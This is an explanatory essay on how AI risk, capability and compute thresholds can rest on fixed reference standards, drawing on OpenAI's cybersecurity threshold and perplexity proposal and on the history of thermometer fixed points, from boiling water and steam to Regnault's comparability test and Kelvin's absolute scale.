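# Justifying fixed reference standards for AI risk thresholds

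## What is a reference standard, and why does a risk threshold need one?

An AI risk threshold is a rule that requires a developer to take extra precautions once some measure of an AI model passes a set point. The developer may have to test the model further, guard it more closely, notify a regulator, or hold it back until better safeguards exist. AI companies write such rules into their safety policies, and governments have begun to write them into regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that sixteen companies committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

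The "Critical" cybersecurity threshold now in force at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows these parts. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level. The quantity is skill at attacking computer systems. The instrument is a set of evaluations, or tests in which the model attempts such tasks, plus any other evidence the company has gathered. The set point is a written description of a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The action is to apply stronger safeguards.

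Each of these parts depends on something staying fixed. Skill at attacking systems has to be a single property that Astra and its predecessors have in different amounts. If an older model were better at finding flaws and a newer one better at exploiting them, there might be no single answer to which was more capable. The tests have to stay equally hard, and the harness has to stay the same. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, and limits on time and tokens. The same model can score higher with more time and better tools.

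The set point is less stable than it looks because it depends on what counts as "well-protected". Defenders repair flaws and buy better tools, so a well-protected network in 2029 may be a very different target from one in 2026, and the same model could meet the description in one year but not the other. The action can also become outdated, since safeguards that are strong enough for a Critical model today must stay strong enough as attackers learn to get around them. OpenAI was already revising its safeguards. Two weeks before the Astra announcement, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that contains its thresholds, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

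A reference standard is something people hold fixed so that they can compare measurements taken at different times or on different systems. It can be a physical object, a set of test questions, a unit, a baseline or an agreed level of harm. Without one, a higher measurement might reflect a change in the model or only a change in the test.

Another reason to fix a risk threshold in advance has little to do with measurement. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to decide in hindsight that the model's risks are acceptable. A threshold set beforehand makes that harder, even if it is fairly arbitrary. A town can set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour without proving that 50 is better than 48, but it does need speedometers that give the same reading at the same speed in every car.

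### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a trigger set at a given amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can forecast this number before training starts and count it fairly easily, so a compute threshold can serve as a simple early filter for models that deserve a closer look. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order set one at 10^26.

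Compute is only indirectly related to harm, though. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but either relationship can fail to hold. Koessler and colleagues therefore call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advise against letting it determine whether a risky step may go ahead.

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is set at something a model can do. When a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards before going further, or pauses. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, since much of the knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine could also help someone design a toxin. Testers can also examine capability more easily than they can estimate risk. Whether harm follows still depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

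The vocabulary is not settled. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, warn that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability together with its safeguards, while others mean the capability alone. In 2023, OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The narrower sense of "capability threshold" is more useful here because it keeps the measurement separate from the response.

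A risk threshold is a trigger set at an estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This is the ideal kind of threshold in principle, because it concerns the harm itself. A company that expresses the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, can also compare them and avoid guarding heavily against one and lightly against the other. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

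Given that weakness, Koessler and colleagues would have companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company first chooses a tolerable level of risk. It then models how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable level. The company uses that level of ability as a guide when setting the capability threshold, and testers check for it from then on.

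This seems sensible, but it also requires the path from ability to harm to stay fixed. The company worked out that path for a world with particular attackers and defences. If those change, the same capability threshold can correspond to a different amount of risk.

### What the numbers can carry

If one model scores 40 and another scores 80, whether the second is "twice as capable" depends on the type of scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies to AI a standard classification of scales, which sorts them by how the numbers can be changed without losing their meaning.

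An ordinal scale gives only the order of items. Perrier's example is leaderboard rank, which shows that model A is above model B but not by how much. Replacing the ranks 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 500 would lose no information, because the order would stay the same.

On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the property, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is one example. Hypothetically, another could be a capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from which items each test-taker gets right. With such a score, we could ask whether the gap between two AI models is as large as the gap between two others, but we couldn't meaningfully say that one model is twice as able as another.

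A ratio scale has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called a multiple of another. Training compute is measured on a ratio scale, since 2 × 10^25 operations are twice as many as 10^25.

A tripwire without a safety margin needs only a scale that puts models in order, since all that matters is whether a model is above or below the line. Adding a safety margin requires a scale that also measures how far below the line a model is. Kasirzadeh (2024) reports in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, another large AI developer, required new evaluations at every fourfold increase in compute. "Fourfold" is meaningful there because compute has a true zero. The same policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Kasirzadeh describes as an ordinal stand-in for catastrophic risk,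 which nobody can observe directly. A model at level 3 is supposed to be riskier than a model at level 2, but the levels don't show how much riskier, or whether the step from 3 to 4 is the same size.

Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks that a model completes. Percentages look like an interval scale, and as counts of tasks they are a perfectly good one. As a measure of ability they may not be. The logistic curve shows how the two can come apart. It turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

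σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x)

Here x is the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, both on the same interval scale, and σ(x) represents the chance of success. When ability equals difficulty, x is 0, e^0 is 1, and σ(0) = 1/2, or 50%. When ability exceeds difficulty by two units, e^-2 is about 0.135, and σ(2) is about 1/1.135, or 88%. When the difference is four units, the chance is about 98%.

So a gain of two units adds 38 percentage points in the first case and only 10 in the second. Someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that progress had slowed, even though ability rose by the same amount both times. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to both the ability and the difficulty leaves x, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. All of this assumes that success rises with ability along this curve, and the units may not be equal if it doesn't.

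### Invariance

Invariance means staying the same under a stated change. For AI tests, the changes that matter most are a different model and a later date. A score of 70% should indicate the same ability for any model, both now and next year. Two models with the same score would differ in ability if one worked out the answers and the other's training data contained them.

Keeping the test fixed does not guarantee this. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, which is 0 on the logarithmic version that OpenAI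 reports.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models below 0.80, with sharp jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross them only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

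The snapshot is a reference standard in that it contains the same files every time, but the meaning of a score has still changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from work done after the initial training, especially teaching models to reason in steps before answering. Pachocki concedes, in a list of caveats reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering perplexity. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score but very different abilities, which invariance is supposed to rule out.

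Perplexity is not obviously an interval scale of intelligence either. Some of the text is unpredictable in principle, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

Comparing companies is even harder, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that even the shape of OpenAI's own curve may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he concedes that there is little held-out data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check.

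The measure still has some use. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz thinks that comparisons within one company's family of models matter most at first. OpenAI also intends to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

The set point can also change over time. Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". InfoCom reports that these limits could shift as human capabilities develop. Because the reference would move by design, anyone comparing two readings would have to know how much human capabilities had changed between them.

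### The dispute

Few people defend arbitrary thresholds. Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic's first policy defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without rigorously justifying those figures. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024, who generally agreed that thresholds should be justified but reached no consensus on how. The options on the questionnaire included the compute behind existing models, scaling laws (the regular relation between compute and performance), studies of how much models help people, expert opinion, and limits borrowed from other industries. An older disagreement about what could justify any standard underlies the disagreement over these options.

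One side holds that repeated, agreeing observations can establish a standard. If different researchers measure the same thing many times by different methods and their readings agree, they can treat it as fixed, and revise that judgement if later readings disagree. They don't need to know why it stays the same. This is close to what Perrier calls the statistical approach to measurement. Researchers rarely have axioms for something like general intelligence, so they collect results, fit a model and check whether the same pattern turns up in other settings. On this view, OpenAI's graph is a decent start. It uses one dataset and a series of models, and new abilities appear as the number falls. Other companies could add their own readings, and a threshold could be based on the pattern if it held up. Waiting for a full theory would mean having no thresholds while models kept improving.

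The other side holds that agreement between measures, however much there is, cannot show that something is constant without a theory of why it should be, because two measures that drift together will keep agreeing. Checking a ruler against a second ruler requires assuming that the second has kept its length. Past agreement is also weakest for new kinds of model, where thresholds matter most, as the step to reasoning models showed for perplexity. Perrier's axiomatic approach shares part of this demand. It starts by stating which relations must hold (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C) and derives from them what kind of scale is possible, though these axioms do not explain why anything stays constant. Pachocki does offer the beginnings of a theory, that new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer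 on the dangers of AI, replied in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Without a theory that predicts this, a developer who sets a limit at a value no model has yet reached is guessing what models beyond it will be able to do.

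## How did the makers of thermometers find points they could treat as fixed?

Thermometer makers faced a version of this dispute in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. To put a scale on a thermometer, a maker needed fixed points, phenomena that always happen at the same temperature. He marked the liquid's level at each one and divided up the space between the marks. But without a thermometer he already trusted, he had no direct way to check that a point was fixed. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people overcame this problem. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), a Mapping Ignorance article on the book, stresses that scientists had to make phenomena stable before they could use them as standards.

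### Early candidates

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the first chapter of Chang's book, lists fixed points that people tried. Around 1600 the physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. The Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, used the most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat. In 1688 Joachim Dalencé proposed the freezing point of water and the melting point of butter, and in about 1727 John Fowler used the hottest water a person could bear with a hand held still.

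Most of these obviously vary, since some winters are colder than others and some people have tougher hands. Halley himself wanted makers to graduate thermometers in a deep pit, where the temperature is nearly the same in summer and winter. But instrument makers also needed a fixed point they could get to, and Encyclopaedia Britannica reported in 1797 that people soon abandoned Halley's idea because it was so inconvenient.

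People could compare candidate fixed points before they had numbers. They used a thermoscope, a tube of liquid without a scale, which shows only whether one thing is warmer than another. If the liquid returns to the same scratch on the glass every time the tube stands in melting snow, but stops at a different place each summer, melting snow is a steadier reference than summer heat. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and then trusted them over that feeling when the two disagreed. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes an old experiment in which someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, while a thermoscope gives a single reading.

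By the 1770s, users of Fahrenheit's scale agreed on two fixed points, melting ice or snow at 32° and boiling water at 212°, but the boiling point caused problems.

### Why boiling water was unreliable

Water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower, as Fahrenheit knew, and thermometer makers could correct for this by reading a barometer. But the boiling temperature varied even at constant pressure. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a 1750s thermometer by George Adams, instrument maker to King George III, that has two boiling points, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". Adams took the idea from Isaac Newton.

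Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan businessman and natural philosopher, tried to find the real boiling temperature of water. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* describes his experiments, which he published in 1772. He reasoned that bubbles of vapour form in the thin layer of water touching the hot surface, so this layer must be hotter than the rest. The layer was too thin to hold a thermometer, so he let small drops of water fall into hot oil and looked for the oil temperature at which they exploded into vapour, about 112°C.

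Next he tried to bring a whole flask of water to the temperature of that first layer. He used a flask with a neck only about a centimetre wide, so that little heat would escape from the surface, and warmed it slowly in an oil bath. Instead of boiling normally, the water produced very large bubbles now and then, some violent enough to throw water out of the flask, while the temperature moved between 100°C and just over 103°C.

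De Luc suspected that dissolved air lowered the temperature at which ordinary water boiled, since vapour could collect in the air bubbles and carry them to the surface. He removed the air by boiling the water, sealing it in a tube while hot so that a vacuum formed as it cooled, and shaking it. Putting in a thermometer let air back in, so he started again with the thermometer already inside and shook the flask for four weeks, even while eating, walking and visiting friends. This airless water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it exploded into vapour.

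He had set out to measure the temperature of true boiling, and the result agreed well with his estimate from the oil, but he no longer knew what true boiling was. Ordinary water boiled steadily only because it was full of air, and pure water hardly boiled at all in the usual sense.

Heating a liquid past its normal boiling point in this way is now called superheating, and it also depends on the vessel. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at 100°C in metal. Adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to 100°C. The University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* describes how later chemists and physicists competed to reach higher temperatures. François Donny reached 137°C with airless water in 1846. Louis Dufour reached 178°C in 1861 with drops floating in other liquids, and Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200°C in 1869.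 Chang repeated some of the simpler experiments in a London laboratory. He found differences of about 3°C between vessels, and his degassed water reached 108 to 109°C before it exploded.

Experimenters found that water has no fixed boiling point by using thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains how this was possible. The extreme temperatures occur before the water boils, and they drop once steady boiling starts. Ordinary carelessness also helped thermometry get started by preventing most superheating. If people left the air in their water and didn't scrub their pots too well, the water boiled near 100°C.

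### The committee of 1776 and the move to steam

In 1776 Henry Cavendish reviewed the Royal Society's instruments. In *An Account of the Meteorological Instruments Used at the Royal Society's House*, he reported that even the best makers marked boiling points at least 2°F apart, and he asked the Society to recommend a uniform method. He also suggested holding the thermometer in the steam above the water, mostly for practical reasons. The maker would not have to keep the water at the right depth and could adjust several thermometers at once.

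The Society appointed a committee of seven, including Cavendish and De Luc. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777) traced most of the disagreement to two causes. One was air pressure, because nobody had settled the barometer reading at which makers should mark the boiling point. Under a rule De Luc derived from experiments at different altitudes, a rise in pressure from 29.5 to 30.5 inches of mercury raises the boiling point by 1.59°F.

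The other cause was the temperature of the mercury in the stem. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree Fahrenheit. Suppose a maker dips the thermometer into boiling water only as far as the freezing mark. The column above the water is then 180 degrees long, and it might be 100 degrees cooler than the bulb. If he now pushes the whole thermometer under, the column warms up and lengthens by

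180 × 100/11,500 ≈ 1.6 degrees

Two makers with identical thermometers and the same pot of water could therefore put the 212° mark more than a degree and a half apart.

The committee then compared water with steam. It used tall metal pots with a lid and a small chimney, and passed the thermometer through a hole in the lid. With the bulb in the water, readings on the same day differed by up to half a degree Fahrenheit depending on how the committee ran the trial. Each extra inch of water above the bulb raised the reading by about 0.06 degrees. Heating the sides of the pot as well as the bottom made the readings less regular.

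Almost none of this mattered when the thermometer was in steam. The speed of boiling changed the reading by at most a tenth of a degree. To see whether steam was cooler near the top of a deep pot, the committee cut two holes in its side, 3 and 21 inches below the lid, and put the bulb through each in turn. The readings were the same.

The committee recommended steam as the most accurate method, and its rules were very specific:

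- The barometer should stand at 29.8 inches, or the maker should correct the mark from a table.
- The bulb should hang in the steam, at least an inch or two above the water, with the boiling mark only just above the lid so that steam surrounds nearly all the mercury.
- The lid should fit closely, and a thin tin plate should lie loose on the chimney, where it keeps air out but lifts to let steam escape.
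- The water should boil briskly, and the maker should wait a minute or two after the mercury seems to have stopped.

If the lid fitted badly, removing the tin plate made the thermometer fall several degrees. The committee advised against hinging the plate, because it could stick and raise the pressure inside. It also asked makers not to change the procedure without testing the change repeatedly.

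The committee chose the figure of 29.8 inches for convenience. It tried thermometers by several makers in the same steam and found that their boiling marks spread over 3¼ degrees. The average of these marks would have been right at a pressure of 29.4 inches, but they varied so much that the committee saw little point in matching it. It preferred a pressure at which makers would need to make corrections less often, and chose 29.8 because this put its boiling point exactly three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's on De Luc's own scale. Another committee could reasonably have chosen 29.7. But no committee can settle by agreement whether steam at the chosen pressure always has the same temperature.

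After correcting for pressure, the committee's temperature readings still varied from day to day. In steam, the differences were usually within a quarter of a degree, though one reading was off by 0.65. The committee wrote that "we do not at all know what this difference could be owing to", but recommended the method anyway.

### Why steam is steadier

The committee had observed that the temperature of steam varied less than that of water, but its members did not agree on why. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes the argument between Cavendish and De Luc. Cavendish thought that water touching a bubble of steam evaporates into it, which uses up heat and cools the surface of the bubble to the normal boiling point. He had no way to calculate whether this happened fast enough. De Luc objected that steam and water are so thoroughly mixed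 in the pot that each should affect the other's temperature. He also doubted that steam had to stay at the boiling point after it left the water.

Still, De Luc saw that the steam readings were steadier than he had expected, and he suggested that they go on testing "without dwelling on causes". The final report put steam first but also allowed two methods that kept the bulb in water, one of them based on De Luc's. In a much harsher test of steam sixty-five years later, the Genevan physicist François Marcet superheated water to more than 105°C and found that the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C.

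The University of Cambridge's *19th-century theories of boiling* traces the explanation to work on the pressure of water vapour. When water evaporates into a closed space until no more can evaporate, the vapour reaches a pressure that depends only on temperature. Enlarging the space makes more water evaporate until the pressure is the same as before, and shrinking it turns some vapour back into water. At 100°C this pressure equals normal atmospheric pressure, about 30 inches of mercury. So at a fixed pressure, the temperature at which vapour and water are in balance is also fixed, however violently or gently the water boils.

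Some vapour pressures were already known in 1777. Cavendish's father, Lord Charles Cavendish, had measured them around 1757, but his surviving figures stop at 75°F, far below boiling. John Dalton and others extended the measurements to 212°F in the nineteenth century. Physicists also kept changing their explanation of superheating. Gay-Lussac and Marcet attributed it to the way water sticks to glass, but Dufour later superheated drops that touched no solid surface. Neither the new measurements nor the changing explanations gave anyone a reason to move the steam point.

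But the steam point had a weakness, which the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken eventually found by reasoning from theory. He knew that water can stay liquid below its freezing point and above its boiling point, so he expected that steam could also cool below its usual temperature without condensing. Around 1880 he let steam into a glass vessel of ordinary air, and a thick white cloud formed. When he filtered the air through cotton wool beforehand, no fog appeared, because the droplets had no dust to form on. Chang concludes that the steam point had seemed so fixed partly because air is nearly always dusty, although the water surface inside Cavendish's pot may also have helped. The committee had never listed dust among its conditions because it had never tried steam without dust.

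This partly supports both sides of the dispute. Careful observation produced a good standard long before anyone could explain it. But more trials in ordinary rooms would probably never have revealed the dependence on dust, which Aitken found because he used a theory to decide where to look.

### The International Temperature Scale

Modern laboratories calibrate thermometers with the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90), which no longer uses boiling water as a fixed point. The scale starts at 0.65 kelvin (K). A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, but the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. ITS-90 has fourteen melting, freezing and triple points, from hydrogen at 13.8033 K to copper at 1357.77 K. A triple point is the temperature at which a substance can be solid, liquid and gas at once. For water this is 273.16 K, or 0.01°C. Because the triple point occurs at only one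 pressure, laboratories that use it don't need to correct for changes in air pressure.

The fixed points give only fourteen temperatures, so the scale also prescribes how to measure the others. Over most of the range, laboratories use a platinum thermometer, whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. A laboratory measures the resistance at a set of fixed points and puts the results into specified equations, which convert any other resistance into a temperature. Above the freezing point of silver, at 1234.93 K, laboratories measure the light from a hot object with a radiation thermometer and use a law of physics to extend the scale upwards from a single fixed point. At the cold end, the scale uses the relation between helium's vapour pressure and its temperature, the same kind of relation that explained the steam point. Two thermometers that both follow the rules can still differ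 slightly between fixed points. DwyerOmega's *The International Temperature Scale of 1990*, a reprint of the official text, describes these differences as negligible for nearly all practical purposes.

ITS-90 followed scales adopted in 1927, 1948 and 1968. According to the *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90*, published by the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM), each was meant to be reproducible and as close as possible to thermodynamic temperature, which the laws of physics define without reference to any particular substance. That idea goes back to Lord Kelvin. ITS-90 still differs from thermodynamic temperature by about 0.01 K near 430 K and about 0.046 K near 1150 K. Metrologists publish these differences, but laboratories keep using the scale because they can all reproduce it.

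In 2019 the definition of the kelvin changed to use a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Physicists therefore now measure the temperature of water's triple point and could in principle revise it. BIPM's *MeP-K-19*, which accompanied the change, kept ITS-90 as a defined scale for practical use. On that scale, water at normal atmospheric pressure boils at about 99.974°C.

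### What a maker of standards can take from this

The NYU notes give a rough order of steps, drawn from Chang's book, for defending a fixed point. The first step is to remove a cause of variation if possible. If it can't be removed, the next is to measure its effect and correct for it. If a small variation remains that nobody can explain, the last is to tolerate it for now. The committee of 1777 took all three steps when it surrounded the stem with steam, printed a table of pressure corrections and accepted the differences between days.

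AI developers can do much the same with their tests. A score published without details of the harness is like a boiling mark without a barometer reading. Like the committee, a tester can also look for causes of variation by running the same model repeatedly and changing only the time limit, then only the tools. If a condition has a regular effect, a correction may be enough; otherwise, everyone has to use the same condition.

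Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they only partly trust, use it to investigate, and then correct it with what they have learned. Using thermometers marked in boiling water, they found that the water's boiling temperature varied, so they switched to steam. He adds that sometimes the corrections don't converge and people have to begin again from a different starting point.

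Finding fixed points may be harder for AI because, unlike water, AI keeps changing while people study it. A new kind of model can make a condition matter that nobody had thought to specify, as filtered air did for steam and reasoning models did for OpenAI's perplexity scores.

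## Can observation alone justify a standard?

Two fixed points give a thermometer maker only two marks. To read anything in between, he has to assume that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, so that halfway up the tube means halfway between freezing and boiling. NYU's notes on the second chapter of Chang's book include a comparison of three thermometers that all read 0° in freezing water and 100° in boiling water:

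| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nothing in the table favours mercury or alcohol as the standard. If mercury expands evenly, alcohol expands too slowly at first and too quickly later. If alcohol expands evenly, mercury expands too quickly at first.

### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). Someone wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can only observe another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. To infer X from Y, they need a law, X = f(Y). But to test that law, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which they can't get without the law.

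Infinitely many laws relating the height of the column to temperature fit the two fixed points. Let Y be the height of the column as a percentage of the distance between the two marks. The laws f(Y) = Y and f(Y) = Y²/100 both give 0° at the bottom mark and 100° at the top one, but halfway up, the first gives 50° and the second gives 25°.

On The HPS Podcast, Chang explains that the two obvious ways to establish how mercury expands with temperature are both circular. One is to plot the volume of mercury against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer that people already trust. The other is to work this out from the physics of heat, but physicists need trustworthy thermometers to develop that physics.

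De Luc thought he could calculate the real temperature. If someone mixes equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, the mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between them, which was 40° on his 80-degree scale. In such a mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6°, olive oil 37.8°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°. Mercury came closest, and De Luc declared that nature had given us this mineral for making thermometers.

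De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. John Dalton disagreed. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, and Dalton's theory was that this reduced their capacity for heat, so the mixture would be hotter than De Luc had calculated. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy's theory implied that it would be cooler. Settling the disagreement would have required measuring how much heat water absorbs at each temperature, which takes a thermometer.

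AI evaluators have the same problem. They want to know how capable a model is, but they observe a score and have no separate measure of the model's true capability to check it against.

### Choosing by convention

Perhaps a standard is a matter of convention, with no fact to discover. A committee could define temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, and everyone else could correct their instruments to match. People already define units this way, and nobody worries that the definition of the metre might be false. *Coordination and Measurement*, a paper on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, describes a deeper version of this idea in his early work, where some principles linking quantities to the world have to come before any measurement because without them there is no definite quantity to measure.

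But if the choice were purely a convention, a water thermometer would be as good as any other. NYU's notes distinguish this "simple-minded" conventionalism from a more sophisticated kind, in which people choose whichever instrument makes the laws of heat simplest. This gives them a reason to choose one liquid over another, and it makes the choice depend partly on the world, because people can't decide by convention which instrument gives the simplest laws.

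The bigger difficulty for risk thresholds is that people want more from them than consistent language. A regulator can define "highly capable" as scoring above 70 on a certain test, and nobody can prove that definition wrong. But the definition doesn't affect whether a model that scores 69 can cause the harm the regulator wants to prevent.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for a way to judge thermometers without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a criterion he called comparability. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong.

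Mercury failed because thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at the same temperature. Regnault compared them with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass read 354°C. A maker who kept mercury as the standard would also have to choose a standard glass.

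Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, so that at 0°C the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. Even near 340°C their readings differed by only 0.29 degrees. Gas thermometers didn't always agree this well. One filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

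Regnault's air thermometers relied on mercury ones, which he used to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this, arguing that the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and that Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

Chang calls the method minimalist overdetermination. An experimenter determines the same quantity in several ways, with as few assumptions as possible, and checks whether the results agree. Regnault still needed one assumption, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can justify it. So even Regnault didn't rely on observation alone, though few people would reject this assumption.

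The philosopher Mariam Thalos defends a position close to Regnault's. She separates the question of whether a quantity can be measured on a given scale from that of how well supported a particular reading is. She argues that, in an important sense, scientists settle the first question before they theorise, though not necessarily earlier in time.

Testing for comparability is more useful for ruling out instruments than for choosing one. Two types of thermometer might each be perfectly consistent but disagree with each other, or every type might fail the test. Instruments of one type can also agree because they share an error, as a hundred rulers from the same faulty mould would.

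AI evaluators could run Regnault's test fairly easily by writing two sets of tasks from the same instructions and giving both to the same models. If a model's score changed a lot from one set to the other, the evaluation would be too unreliable to support a threshold. If the scores agreed, the evaluators would know they were measuring something consistently, but not what it was.

### Kelvin's definition from theory

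As Mapping Ignorance notes, the modern reason for trusting gas thermometers comes from theory. In an ideal gas, an imaginary gas that real ones resemble, there is a simple linear relation to absolute temperature. But a theory can support the right instrument for the wrong reasons. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for the air thermometer from the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He took the pressure of a gas to be

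P = K₁ρ²c²

where ρ is the density of the gas, c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule and K₁ is a constant. He took temperature to be

T = K₂ρc²

Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. If the pressure stays the same and the temperature doubles, the density must halve, so the volume doubles. Gas therefore expands evenly with temperature. This is very nearly true of air, although caloric doesn't exist.

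William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but thought the air thermometer still depended too much on a particular substance. In 1848 he called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though the points were close enough together for practical purposes. He wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on mercury, air or any other material.

Thomson based his 1848 temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. An engine takes in heat at a high temperature, does some work, and gives out heat at a lower temperature. Carnot had shown that the efficiency of a perfect engine depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance is inside it. Thomson defined the degree so that a unit of heat descending by one degree would do the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

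Carnot had assumed that all the heat that entered the engine also left it. James Joule convinced Thomson that some of it turns into work, and in 1854 Thomson adopted a new definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Suppose a perfect engine takes in 1,366 units of heat at the boiling point of water and gives out 1,000 at the freezing point. The boiling temperature is then 1.366 times the freezing temperature. If they are 100 degrees apart, the freezing temperature must be 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

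This is the strongest case for theory, because it explains what the number means and why the choice of material shouldn't affect it. But theory left Thomson more than one option. His 1848 and 1854 definitions were both independent of any substance, yet they produced different scales. NYU's notes on Chang's fourth chapter show that 200° on the air thermometer was only about 180° on the 1848 scale. The 1854 scale stayed within half a degree of the air thermometer up to 300°. Thomson called the assumption behind the second definition "more convenient", and he relied on its close match with air thermometers in defining temperature, so those instruments had helped to shape the theory that was supposed to test them.

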